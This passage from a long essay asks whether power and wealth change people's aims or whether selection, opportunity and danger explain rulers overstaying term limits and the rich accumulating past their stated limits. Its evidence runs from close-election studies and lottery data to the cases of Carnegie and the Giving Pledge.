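| Ortega | Implied by his cause | Yes | No clear statement about himself |
| Ouattara | Said he wouldn't run in 2020 | Yes | He had a fair reason the first time |
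| Washington | Retirement, announced in 1783 | Yes, in 1789 | The excess served another aim, and he stopped |
| Mandela | One term | No | There was no excess |
| Nyerere, Diocletian, Wangchuck | No clear personal limit | Can't say | There is nothing to compare their conduct with |

### What separates them

The clearest difference is whether anyone could stop the ruler. Versteeg and colleagues found that when attempts to stay failed, it was nearly always because of widespread popular resistance. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the legislature. Courts mostly did not help stop rulers, and they played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Colombia's constitutional court was the only national court that had halted an attempt. Senegal's Constitutional Council has since blocked President Macky Sall from delaying the February 2024 election, though strong public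 opposition helped. Versteeg told the University of Virginia School of Law that evasion is rare in consolidated democracies.

All this fits the suspicion that people are moderate mainly because their means are limited. Presidents in strong and weak democracies may want much the same thing and differ in what they can get away with. But outside pressure can't explain why Wangchuck gave up power, and it doesn't easily explain why Nyerere did, since he could probably have stayed in office.

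The men who left voluntarily also tended to prepare for it early. Washington had a farewell address drafted four years before he published one, Mandela had a deputy ready, and Wangchuck gave other people the power to remove him while he was still popular. Museveni, by contrast, lost or dismissed the people who might have replaced him. Preparation may make leaving easier because more people come to count on it. Or rulers may prepare because they already mean to leave, in which case preparation doesn't explain why they left. Whether rulers leave may also depend on what they have to fear after leaving office and what sort of person fights to get there.

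Washington and the others are famous because they left, so their cases don't show how common leaving is. The unremarkable presidents in Versteeg and colleagues' data are better evidence. Even outside the strongest democracies, about half of those who reached the end of their last term made no attempt to stay. Some surely left because they respected the limit, but this group also includes Rawlings, who didn't like his odds. Two-thirds of attempts succeeded, but the presidents who tried were presumably the ones who expected to succeed, so those who left may have had a worse chance.

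## Does power change rulers, or do selection and danger explain the record?

A president who promised to leave and then stays may have changed in office, as Eriya Kategaya believed Museveni had. But he may have been just as determined to keep power when he made the promise. He may want to leave but fear that his successor would put him in prison. Or he may wrongly believe the country wants him to stay, because nobody around him will say otherwise. His aims have changed only in the first case. If the other explanations account for most of the record, overstaying presidents are weak evidence about how power affects values.

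### Were they like this before?

Even weak selection can put a lot of grasping people in office, because a political career has many stages. Suppose one person in ten would cling to office past its limit if they could. Suppose that at each of five stages, from joining a party to winning the presidency, such people are one and a half times as likely as everyone else to get through. The ratio of such people to everyone else rises from 1:9 to about 7.6:9, so they make up 46 percent of presidents, although nobody has changed. The figures are invented, but the result is close to the share of term-limited presidents outside the strongest democracies who try to stay.

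Researchers can test whether dishonest people are more likely to want public office by studying students who haven't yet started a career. A common way to measure cheating is to have people roll a die in private and pay them according to the numbers they report. A single report can't show whether someone cheated, but honest reports average 3.5, so someone who averages 5 over forty rolls is almost certainly lying.

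In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs, while students who showed more concern for others were less likely to want them. Civil servants who cheated on the task were also more likely to be corrupt at work, so the task seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory. The students' stated views on corruption didn't systematically predict which jobs they preferred, so asking applicants about bribery would have missed the pattern, and hiring the most able applicants wouldn't have helped either.

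The pattern is reversed in Denmark, where *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that honest people were more drawn to public service, while dishonest people cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. If the graspers in the example were two-thirds as likely as others to get through each stage, they would make up about 1.4 percent of presidents instead of 46 percent.

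Danish public servants earn less than they could in private firms, and the American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) raises the possibility that this helps keep the workforce honest. But in interviews summarised on Grantome, a database of research grants, local officials in Malawi and Zambia said that better pay would reduce the need for corrupt income, which equalled about 40 percent of their salaries on average and paid for things like school fees and medical care. They would benefit from higher pay, but both views could be right. A raise might lead current officials to steal less while also attracting more people who want the job for the money.

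Selection also continues after people have gained power. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, studied the effects of requiring Indian politicians to disclose their finances. The share of incumbents who left rose by 13 percentage points, and those who stayed in the race became more likely to win. Some of those who left may just have valued their privacy. Still, a rule like this can change how office-holders behave on average without changing anyone's character.

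Voters do some of the selecting too. In the laboratory study *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, players elected representatives to decide how much to contribute to a common effort. The representatives whom voters kept after the first game had contributed significantly less than those they voted out. Most players who had pledged to be fair still voted for fair candidates, so support for selfish representatives came mainly from selfish voters.

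Nobody has given this kind of test to future presidents, and students choosing a career are very different from heads of state. But the contrast between India and Denmark shows that public office does not always attract the worst people. Selection also doesn't easily explain a ruler who meant his early promises, because that explanation requires him to have been lying or to have had a disposition that neither he nor his friends knew about.

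### When leaving is dangerous

Political scientists often assume that leaders want to stay in office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, argues that leaders must also care about how they leave. They can lose office through ill health, by regular means such as an election, or by irregular means such as a coup, and what happens to them afterwards depends significantly on how they left.

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, built a formal model of how the danger of losing office affects leaders' decisions about war. A leader who could end a war by giving up a province has a strong reason to keep fighting if he might lose his job over the concession and then face exile or prison. Making peace is less risky for him if the worst he can expect is a quiet retirement. The model predicts that leaders will be more willing to compromise where the result matters less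 to their hold on office and where losing office carries milder punishment. It successfully predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime became involved in wars.

Debs and Goemans studied war, but the same reasoning applies to a president deciding whether to step down. A ruler who would rather retire than stay in office might value a safe retirement at 10, a safe lifetime in office at 6, and prison or a violent death at −40. If staying carries a 10 percent chance of a violent overthrow, it is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 40 = 1.4. If leaving carries a chance *p* of punishment, it is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*.

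| Chance of punishment after leaving | Value of leaving | Value of staying | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 1.4 | Leaves |
| 15% | 2.5 | 1.4 | Leaves |
| 20% | 0 | 1.4 | Stays |
| 40% | −10 | 1.4 | Stays |

The ruler starts to cling to office once the risk of punishment passes about 17 percent, even though he still likes retirement better than ruling. An observer who saw him jail his rivals and rewrite the constitution would probably conclude that he loved power. Staying may also increase the risk. If he jails opponents to remain in office, he gives them more to charge him with, so his chance of punishment might rise from 20 percent to 40 percent in five years. By the end of his third term, he may no longer be able to leave safely, even if he could have after his first.

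Presidents in consolidated democracies rarely evade term limits. Those countries make it harder to stay in office, but they also tend to make it safer to leave, and counting evasions can't separate the two effects.

In principle, one could test whether fear keeps a ruler in office by offering him immunity. If he leaves, fear was probably what kept him there, but a refusal wouldn't settle the question, because he knows the next parliament may be able to cancel the immunity. His conduct before he had much to fear would be better evidence. Danger can't easily explain why a popular president with a clean record starts work on a third term, or why a ruler commits the crimes that later make retirement dangerous. It does explain why a ruler who has done something wrong, for whatever reason, then holds on to power.

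### When nobody tells the ruler the truth

A ruler's aims may stay the same while his information gets worse. Officials who depend on him for their jobs have reason to hide bad news, and that reason grows with his power to punish them. Political scientists sometimes call this the dictator's dilemma.

Suppose a farm programme is failing in 50 of 100 districts. If every local official reports honestly, the ruler receives 50 bad reports and knows where to send help. Now suppose the officials are frightened, and only one in ten of those with a failing programme admits it. The ruler receives 5 bad reports and 95 good ones, and 45 of the good ones are false. Even if he knows how often officials lie, he can infer from a good report only that the programme has a 53 percent chance of working in that district, up from 50 percent before he read it. Being suspicious won't help him find the other 45 failing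 districts, because the false reports look the same as the honest good ones.

A ruler in this position could do a lot of damage while still wanting exactly what he wanted on his first day. He could also honestly believe that he is indispensable. If his ministers and the newspapers praise him, and nobody dares to run a serious campaign against him, he has little evidence to the contrary.

It is hard to say how much of the record this explains, because we would need to know both what a ruler's advisers told him and what they believed, and evidence of what they believed rarely survives. It also can't fully explain a ruler who closes a critical newspaper or dismisses a minister for disagreeing with him. Fear can silence people without the ruler intending it, but this ruler has heard the bad news and punished someone for it. His later ignorance is partly his own doing, and we still have to explain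 why he preferred it.

### Politicians who barely won

Ideally, researchers would assign offices at random, as they do in laboratory games, and close elections come fairly near to this. A candidate who wins by a handful of votes is usually much like one who loses by a handful, and rain on election day may have decided between them. If the winners later behave differently from the losers, the office is a more likely explanation than the sort of person who runs for it.

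*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) compared politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won an earlier election with those who had narrowly lost. Both groups played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to repay what other people do for you. Holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

This is probably the most direct evidence from real politics that office changes how people behave, and the change appeared in a game, away from the opportunities of the job. But it isn't clear that anyone's aims changed. Politicians regularly trade favours, and a councillor who never returns one will soon find that nobody votes for her projects. The winners may therefore have learned a habit of repaying favours in office and carried it into the game. A shard theorist would expect something like this, since the job repeatedly rewards that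 habit.

It also isn't clear whether the change is for the better. Reciprocity supports honest legislative bargains, but it also supports bribery, because someone who pays a bribe has no contract and must trust the official to deliver. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had community leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a corruption game. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had observed taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour. By this measure, a politician who pockets a bribe and does nothing is less reciprocal than one who keeps the corrupt bargain.

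Winning an election may also affect people apart from any power it brings, so some apparent effects of holding office could come from how people got it. In a laboratory experiment by Drazen and Ozbay (2019), elected leaders were more likely than appointed ones to choose an unselfish policy, and they favoured the voter over the losing candidate. Drazen and Ozbay think the elected leaders were returning the favour of the vote. Geng, Weiss and Wolff (2011) give a different explanation. In their experiment, people elected on the basis of a self-description took as much as people picked at random, while those who had made promises felt partly bound by them.

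Comparing politicians with ordinary citizens is less informative, because it can't separate the effects of holding office from differences in who becomes a politician, but it does suggest that generosity depends on being seen. *Politicians Institutional Incentives And Citizen Welfare* (Iversen 2024) describes games in rural India in which village politicians and other villagers were about equally generous in two of the versions without promises. Once players could make promises, politicians promised more and gave more. The politicians' average giving rose from about 8 percent of their money when they were anonymous to about 50 percent when the dealings became personal. A politician's values may therefore stay the same even when their generosity changes with how visible they are.

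### What office does to a politician's wealth

India requires all candidates to disclose their assets. In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) used these disclosures to compare the winners of state elections with the runners-up. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster, and the gap remained in close elections. It was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers. In the working-paper version, they estimated that ministers' assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of candidates who hadn't won.

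These differences compound. After five years, a runner-up whose wealth grows by 10 percent a year has 1.6 times as much as at the start, a winner at 14 percent has 1.9 times as much, and a minister at 30 percent has 3.7 times as much.

Both candidates in a close election ran, so it is hard to attribute the gap between them to the kind of person who runs for office. But the gap doesn't show that office made the winner greedier. If the two candidates are alike, the runner-up would probably have done the same with the same opportunities. The comparison also requires both candidates to run again, so it misses anyone who retired, whether they had grown rich or become disgusted with politics. And part of the gap comes from incumbents who lost their seats and then did badly, which gives sitting politicians a financial reason to stay in office.

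Other evidence from India also points to opportunity. Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) studied close elections in districts affected by the country's 2005 opening to foreign investment. Among the winners, only those with influence over the transfer of bureaucrats had abnormal growth in their assets. *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) followed senior bureaucrats, who have fixed salaries, and found that the annual growth rate of their assets was 10 percent higher after they moved to an important ministry. Comparing the same people before and after a move removes one kind of selection, but ministries don't choose their officials at random and may prefer people who know how to be useful.

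*On the Returns to Holding Political Office* (Berg, 2020) compared Swedish local politicians who barely won a seat with candidates of the same party who barely missed one, using data on everyone who ran between 1991 and 2006. The winners gained no money in either the short or the long run. If office by itself made people want money, narrow winners should get richer everywhere, including Sweden. But Swedish councils may offer little to steal, the candidates may be unwilling to steal it, or a council seat may give too little power to change anyone.

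### Rulers who never asked for the job

Most hereditary monarchs didn't have to want power to get it, so studying them avoids one of the main problems with studying politicians. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses this to study how much a ruler's ability mattered to the state, covering 339 European monarchs in 13 states between roughly 1000 and 1800. Its ratings of ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century lecturer in biology who graded monarchs as capable, incapable or in between.

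Woods may have called a king clever because his country did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding as a source of chance variation in rulers' ability. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children's minds, and much of the harm was hidden in distant branches of the family tree. Carlos II of Spain's parents were uncle and niece, which alone gives an inbreeding coefficient of 12.5. Earlier marriages between relatives raised his to 25.36, about the same as for the child of a brother and sister. Woods believed that marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so his prejudice should have hidden the effect of inbreeding rather than created it.

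An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's inbreeding reduced the state's territory by about 5 percent over a reign and its urban population by about 4 percent. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to isolate the effect of ability and found that a ruler one standard deviation more capable expanded territory by 16 percent. More capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles. This makes it easier to believe that an incompetent ruler can ruin a country without having bad aims.

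Under monarchs whose authority faced no substantial limits, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability raised territory by about 14 percent and urban population by about 16 percent. Under constrained monarchs, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Before 1600, ability mattered about as much in England as in France or Spain, but it had no detectable effect in England afterwards, as parliament grew stronger. Constraints seem to block the influence of rulers' good qualities as well as bad ones, though the result is about what rulers achieved, not how greedy they were.

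The study has a serious gap as evidence on whether power changes people. Chance decided how able each monarch was, but all of them had thrones, so the study has no comparison group without power. Woods also tried to keep moral traits out of his ratings of intellect, so a kind genius and a cruel one would have got the same rating. An heir who grew up expecting to rule never had an ordinary life in which to form standards of behavior that power could later weaken.

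### How much is left for a change of aims

We can probably explain most of the rulers' record without assuming that power changed their aims. Opportunity accounts for the Indian fortunes about as well as new greed would. Danger can keep a reluctant ruler in office for decades, and moderate selection over several stages could bring enough people to power who always meant to stay. The Zambian result is the main exception, but it concerns a habit of repaying favours, which is fairly different from a love of office.

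These explanations don't easily account for rulers who seem to have sincerely accepted a limit on their power early on, then began to undermine it while they could still leave safely and still had people around them who would disagree. Museveni around 2003 may be one. Kategaya opposed the change, so Museveni must have had honest advice, but we don't know how safe he felt. There may be many others whose early opinions nobody wrote down. A few doubtful cases leave open the possibility that power changes what a ruler wants, but we can't estimate from them how often it does.

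Close elections could give a better answer. Researchers could ask every candidate before the vote what an office-holder may properly take and how long anyone should serve, then ask the narrow winners and losers again some years later. If only the winners had become more lenient, neither selection nor ordinary ageing would explain it. Researchers could also ask about politicians in other countries, because a winner with something to hide has much less reason to defend a stranger than himself. India already requires every candidate to declare their assets, so adding a few questions would cost little, although candidates may not answer candidly.

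## Do people stop accumulating once they have what they called enough?

Danger explains much less of the behavior of the rich than of rulers. Researchers can also ask people how much money would be enough while they still have far less.

### What people say would be enough

For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life." In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries most people thought $1 million would be enough. These are large sums, but they had to cover a whole life, and participants could have asked for any amount.

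According to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, the share of people who wanted as much money as they could get ranged from 8 to 39 percent across countries. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more common in countries that put the group first and accept inequality. Indonesia does both and had the highest share, but China also does both and had a low share.

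If people who want unlimited money also value power and success, they probably make up a larger share of the rich than of everyone else. If they were 20 percent of the population and five times as likely as others to make more than $10 million, they would be about 56 percent of the people who did. Their share should be even higher among people with larger fortunes, because those who really had enough at $10 million would stop there.

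People can easily name a modest figure in a survey, though, and most of those who named one will never have to stick to it. The best test would be to ask the same people again after they had made the money. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues instead asked people who were already rich, which is less informative but still useful.

The second of two surveys in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used answers from 2,026 people in 17 countries who were worth at least $1 million. They rated their happiness from 1 to 10, and those below 10 then said how much more wealth would raise it by one point. About 37 percent said that no increase would, 22 percent said they would need to double their wealth, and 18 percent said they would need 50 percent more. They were also asked how much wealth they would need to reach 10,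 and the most common answer was ten times what they had.

The answers followed much the same pattern at every level of wealth, which suggests that people's idea of enough grows along with their fortune. If these people had a fixed amount in mind, the richer ones should have needed a smaller proportional increase. Someone who wants $10 million needs five times as much at $2 million, but only a quarter more at $8 million. However, Donnelly and colleagues surveyed different people at one point in time, so the richest may always have wanted more than the others did.

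Someone who says that no increase would make them happier may be content, or may think more money wouldn't fix whatever is making them unhappy. The question about reaching 10 also went only to people who rated themselves 8 or lower and thought more money would help, so the answer of ten times as much comes from the less satisfied respondents.

The millionaires who expected to be a full point happier if they doubled their wealth were probably too optimistic. Average happiness in the different wealth groups ranged from 7.72 to 8.03, so people with over $10 million were at most about a third of a point happier than those with one or two million. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect that another million would satisfy them.

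### Earning more than one can use

In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied people who could easily earn more than they could use. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music, and could press a key to interrupt it with a short noise like someone sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. They could eat their chocolates afterwards, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

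The high earners collected 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). The low earners collected 2.5. That works out to about 214 presses for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, so a sixfold rise in pay reduced work by less than a third. The high earners needed only 86 presses to earn what they ate. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

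People could have predicted fairly well how many chocolates they would want. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* explains that the forecast of just under four came from a separate group who had only heard the procedure described. The high earners therefore earned more chocolates than people like them would want, but they didn't exceed a limit they had set themselves.

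In another experiment, half the participants did think first about how many jokes they wanted to earn. The jokes they earned then appeared on a screen one after another for three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The ideal number averaged 6.6. Participants who thought about a limit first earned 6.9, while those who just started working earned 11.3 and were less happy at the end. So people do keep to a limit when they have just set it and the task takes a few minutes.

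Hsee and colleagues also tried capping what people could earn. Participants now needed only 10 presses to earn a chocolate, and some got a message after their twelfth chocolate saying they couldn't earn any more. They could still make the noise for no reward, but they made less of it than participants without a cap, listened to more music and rated themselves happier.

The participants seem to have kept accumulating chocolates because nothing prompted them to ask whether they had enough. The usual accounts of how money becomes an end don't fit here, since the participants hadn't had years to grow fond of chocolates, as Mill's miser grows fond of money, and didn't need them for protection. If some rich people are like this, asking them at the right time whether they have enough might do more than appealing to their conscience.

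In Aubrey Daniels International's *Overearning?*, the psychologist Andy Lattal thinks the experiment shows only that students earned more chocolates than they ate. He argues that people repeat what rewards them, so something about the task must have been rewarding, and the researchers never found out what. The experiment with the cap partly addresses this objection, because people pressed less once they could earn nothing, so they can't have liked the noise itself. They might still have enjoyed watching their pile of chocolates grow, but then the cap should have made them less happy. Instead, they rated themselves happier, though Lattal doesn't trust such ratings.

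The task is also very artificial. Hsee considers this an advantage, because a banker who works late may be saving for retirement or for her children, whereas nobody in the laboratory had any such reason to earn more. This is a good defence of the claim that overearning exists, but it doesn't help us estimate how common it is among bankers, who give up far more than a few seconds of piano music and have many years to notice that they are overearning. Participants who weren't sure how hungry they would be also had some reason to earn one or two spare chocolates, but little reason to earn six.

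### Money that arrives by chance

Most people who have a lot of money wanted it and worked for it. Lottery winners mostly just bought a ticket, so they are better evidence of how money affects people who aren't unusually good at getting it.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players through official records for *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). They compared only players with the same chance of winning a given amount, such as those who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent of the average. The reduction began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week per million kronor, and the share who worked at all fell by about two percentage points.

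Most winners therefore took a little more free time and otherwise carried on as before. That is fairly sensible, because a million kronor was only about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income and raised the average winner's lifetime resources by about a fifth. Cesarini and colleagues report that standard economic models of saving and work predict the response fairly well.

There is also no sign that winning made people want more money. Several earlier studies had found that people who come into money tend to start businesses, but these winners earned less from self-employment than before. If sudden wealth quickly brought out a hidden drive to accumulate, in the way Yudkowsky thinks power brings out a hidden taste for ruling, we might expect winners to put some extra effort into making the prize grow. However, few of the prizes were large enough to make anyone powerful. Fewer than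 1,500 were worth a million kronor or more.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) later surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. More money still does people some good at this level, so someone who wants another $100,000 isn't necessarily pursuing money beyond the point where it improves their life.

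### Why the richest keep saving

Economists usually assume that people save in order to spend the money later. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that the richest American households have too much wealth for this to explain their saving. He compared the wealth of the top 1 percent with the predictions of a model in which people save for retirement and emergencies. Even when he assumed that people cared as much about the distant future as about the present, the model predicted far less wealth than these households held.

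People who save only for themselves should also run down their wealth in old age, but the richest households didn't noticeably do so. They could have bought annuities, which pay an income until death. Yet households over 65 in the top 1 percent held only about 10 percent of their wealth in this form, counting Social Security and their homes, compared with 55 percent for the average household of that age. Carroll acknowledges that annuities have drawbacks and that old people may want cash in case of a huge medical bill, but medical bills don't come close to explaining the largest fortunes. Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion at the time, and with a 10 percent return he would have had to spend over $10 million a day to keep his wealth from growing.

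Saving for their children does not seem to explain why rich people keep accumulating. Only 2 percent of the richest households in a 1992 survey gave leaving an inheritance as their main reason to save, and only 4 percent put it among their top five. If heirs were the reason, rich old people without children should spend more freely than those with children. But almost none of them said they spent more than their income, while 23 percent of those with children had done so in the past year. Some of the parents' spending may have been gifts to their children, and the surveys included very few rich, elderly, childless people. Still, tax records on people who died in 1982 show that the childless left about as much as parents did.

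Carroll concludes that the rich get something from wealth they never spend. A simplified version of his model shows how this could work. Someone with total wealth W spends c and keeps s, so that c + s = W, and the value they get is

−1/c + ln s.

Both terms rise, but the benefit of extra spending shrinks faster. An extra unit of spending adds 1/c², and an extra unit of wealth kept adds 1/s. The person does best when these are equal, which is when c² = s.

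| Total wealth W | Spent c | Kept s | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The person has the same tastes in every row, but ends up keeping 99 percent of a fortune because there is little left that they want to buy. Carroll points out that even a mild liking for owning things can lead to this, if it fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending. His full model also has a threshold below which people spend everything, so a person of modest means could have this liking without ever acting on it.

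This explains how someone could pass their own limit without power or money changing what they care about. A clerk who says $1 million would be plenty is probably thinking of what it would buy. He may be right that it would buy everything he wants, and still find, once he has it, that he likes having the money. Carroll suspects most of us would behave as the rich do if we had their money.

But most of Bain and Bongiorno's participants named an amount that would be enough for them, and Carroll's formula has no such amount, because ln s rises without limit. The formula better describes the minority with unlimited wants. The two accounts could both be right if most of the very rich belong to that minority, but then Carroll would be wrong about everyone else.

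Carroll also repeats the economist Joan Robinson's old complaint about explanations of this kind, that one can explain any behaviour by assuming that people enjoy it. He therefore looks at what rich people have said about their own motives, and many talked about something other than money. James Stillman, a financier of the Gilded Age, recalled that "'Twasn't the money we were after, 'twas the power." Cornelius Vanderbilt warned that anyone who gave away their surplus would give away control. The oilman H. L. Hunt called money a way of keeping score, and said that someone with $200,000 a year was practically as well off as he was.

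On this reading, wealth is useful to its owner even when he doesn't spend it. A man who owns most of a company's shares can hire, fire and build as he likes while he keeps them, and the value of his shares may win him admiration. Carroll argues that saving looks the same whether the saver loves money, power or status, or is planning to found a university. He doesn't need to separate these motives to predict how much people save, but the differences matter when asking whether money has become an end. Someone who comes to love money for itself has changed ends, while a shareholder who wants control is using money as a means, though perhaps to an end that he pursues too far.

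We can learn more from whether and how rich people give their money away. Someone who loves money should find it hard to give away, while someone who loves power should prefer to give it to an organisation they control.

### Andrew Carnegie's note

When Andrew Carnegie wrote his note at a New York hotel in December 1868, he had assets of $400,000 and an income of about $56,000 a year, according to American Heritage's *The Rich Man's Burden And How Andrew Carnegie Unloaded It* (2025). He had come from Scotland at 13 and started work in a textile mill at $1.20 a week.

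In the note, which his birthplace museum has published as *Carnegie's Memo to Self*, Carnegie planned to leave business at 35. He would take two years to arrange his business so that it brought in at least $50,000 a year. "Beyond this never earn," he wrote, and he would spend any surplus each year on good causes. He would then study in Oxford for three years, move to London, buy control of a newspaper and take part in public life, especially on education and the condition of the poor.

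He set the $50,000 limit because he was afraid of what making money would do to him, not because that sum would buy everything he wanted. He called the worship of money the most debasing kind of idolatry and observed that he pushed "inordinately" at whatever he took up. He wrote that spending much longer thinking mostly about how to make money quickly would degrade him "beyond hope of permanent recovery."

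Andrew Carnegie stayed in business for another 32 years after setting himself an income limit of $50,000 a year. In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan bought his steel company for $480 million and congratulated him on being the richest man in the world. After the sale, Carnegie's bonds and other investments paid him more than $15 million a year, over 300 times his limit.

Carnegie had put on record how much would be enough for him, and as his wealth grew enormously, he went far past that amount. His case leaves open whether the excess served some other aim and whether he had good reasons to change his mind.

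Carnegie financed 2,509 public libraries, most of which wouldn't have had his money if he had kept to his plan, and by 1913 the New York Herald put his total gifts at $332 million. But these gifts don't address the worry in his 1868 note that making more money would degrade him. He already meant to give away his surplus then, so he must have known that a larger fortune would allow larger gifts, and he set the limit anyway. To justify exceeding the limit by the note's own standard, one would have to argue that 32 more years of making money didn't degrade him.

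Carnegie published a new standard in 1889, in an essay that became known as "The Gospel of Wealth." A rich man could earn without limit, but he should live modestly, provide moderately for his family and treat the rest as a trust fund, to spend for the public's benefit during his lifetime. Carnegie wrote this almost twenty years after he had meant to retire, which makes it look like an excuse. An American Heritage article argues that he needed one, and quotes a remark from another of his essays that the rich might find "refuge from self-questioning" in giving.

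The theologian William Jewett Tucker objected in 1891 that Carnegie assumed wealth should belong to a few people, and so turned a question about justice into one about charity. The objection seems strong, because if Carnegie believed he could spend money on the public better than they could spend it themselves, he had a reason not to pay his workers more.

The new standard looks better by other tests. Carnegie urged it on other millionaires and kept to it himself, although it cost him nearly everything he had. Before the sale he had given away about $16 million, a small part of his fortune. As he left for Europe in the spring of 1901, he gave $11.2 million in three letters written in one day. By 1910 he had given away $180 million but still had almost as much left, because interest came in faster than he could find uses for it. His friend Elihu Root suggested handing the problem to other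 people, so in 1911 he put $125 million into a new foundation, the Carnegie Corporation. Carroll puts his lifetime giving at over 90 percent of his fortune.

If Carnegie had come to love money for itself, as in Mill's account, he should have found it painful to part with. He seems to have lost interest in making more soon after he left his business. That is closer to what reward learning predicts, since he no longer had the deals and rivals that had kept him going. But *Utility from Accumulation* presents an economic model in which people who enjoy holding wealth save more than others and, in the long run, also give more. A large gift late in life is therefore weak evidence that the giver never cared about having the money.

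Carnegie may also have exchanged one excess for another. British towns thanked him for libraries by granting him their Freedom, a medieval honour that came with a procession and a decorated casket. He collected 57 of these, including six in six days, and wrote to friends that he was "never so busy, never so happy." Poultney Bigelow, who had worked with him on New York's libraries, thought he was buying flattery. American Heritage considers this unfair, because Carnegie also privately paid pensions to many people and denied wanting his name next to Benjamin Franklin's on a Boston institute. Both descriptions are probably accurate. In 1868 he had predicted that he would push inordinately at anything he took up, and he did so with philanthropy too.

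He broke the limit he had set and returned to the purpose behind it about thirty years late. He never lived the life of study and journalism he had planned, and we can't tell from his later giving whether the years in between changed him in the way he feared.

We also can't tell from Carnegie how often this happens. The historian Frederic Cople Jaher, whom Carroll quotes, found that the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson also promised himself he would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. But people who retire at 35 on $50,000 a year don't usually get into histories of the very rich, so there may have been dozens of them for every Carnegie.

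### What the rich give

We can compare the complaint that Carnegie gave for the sake of his reputation with how people behave in general. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review by Junhui Wu and colleagues that pooled 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. People of higher social class, measured by things like income, education or perceived rank, were slightly more likely to help, share or cooperate. The correlation was 0.065, about a third as strong as the one Wei and Jiao found between power and approach behaviour.

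The correlation between being richer and helping more was stronger when helping took time or money than when people only stated an intention, so richer people did more than say they would help. It was 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private, which suggests that richer people help partly to protect their reputation. They can also afford to give more. Few if any of the participants were billionaires, and a correlation can't show that money made anyone kinder, but the result is evidence against the common idea that more money generally makes people selfish.

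The Giving Pledge provides better evidence about billionaires than biographies do, because its members signed before anyone knew what they would do. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, either during their lives or when they die.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) followed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in its first year. The researchers work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on great fortunes. Of the signers, 32 were still billionaires, and those 32 together were 283 percent richer than in 2010, or 166 percent after inflation. Another 14 had died. The other 11 had fallen below a billion dollars, seven of them mainly because they had given so much away, though many of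 those seven had started with only a little over a billion.

Collins and colleagues estimated that only one living couple who signed the pledge in 2010, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away more than half of their wealth. The others can still keep the promise in their wills, so the signers who have died are better evidence. Of the 22 American signers who had died, including some who joined after 2010, eight had given at least half. That number could rise, because some of the estates weren't yet settled.

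The living signers mostly got richer because their shares rose in value. Their wealth grew 283 percent over 15 years, or about 9.4 percent a year, even after their gifts. They would have had to give away roughly another 9 percent of it every year to keep it from growing. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, Chuck Collins says this is "not the fault of the billionaires." The signers aren't to blame for share prices, but they do decide how quickly to give. MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion and is still getting richer from her Amazon shares, according to Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*. The investor George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 percent of his wealth by Forbes' estimate.

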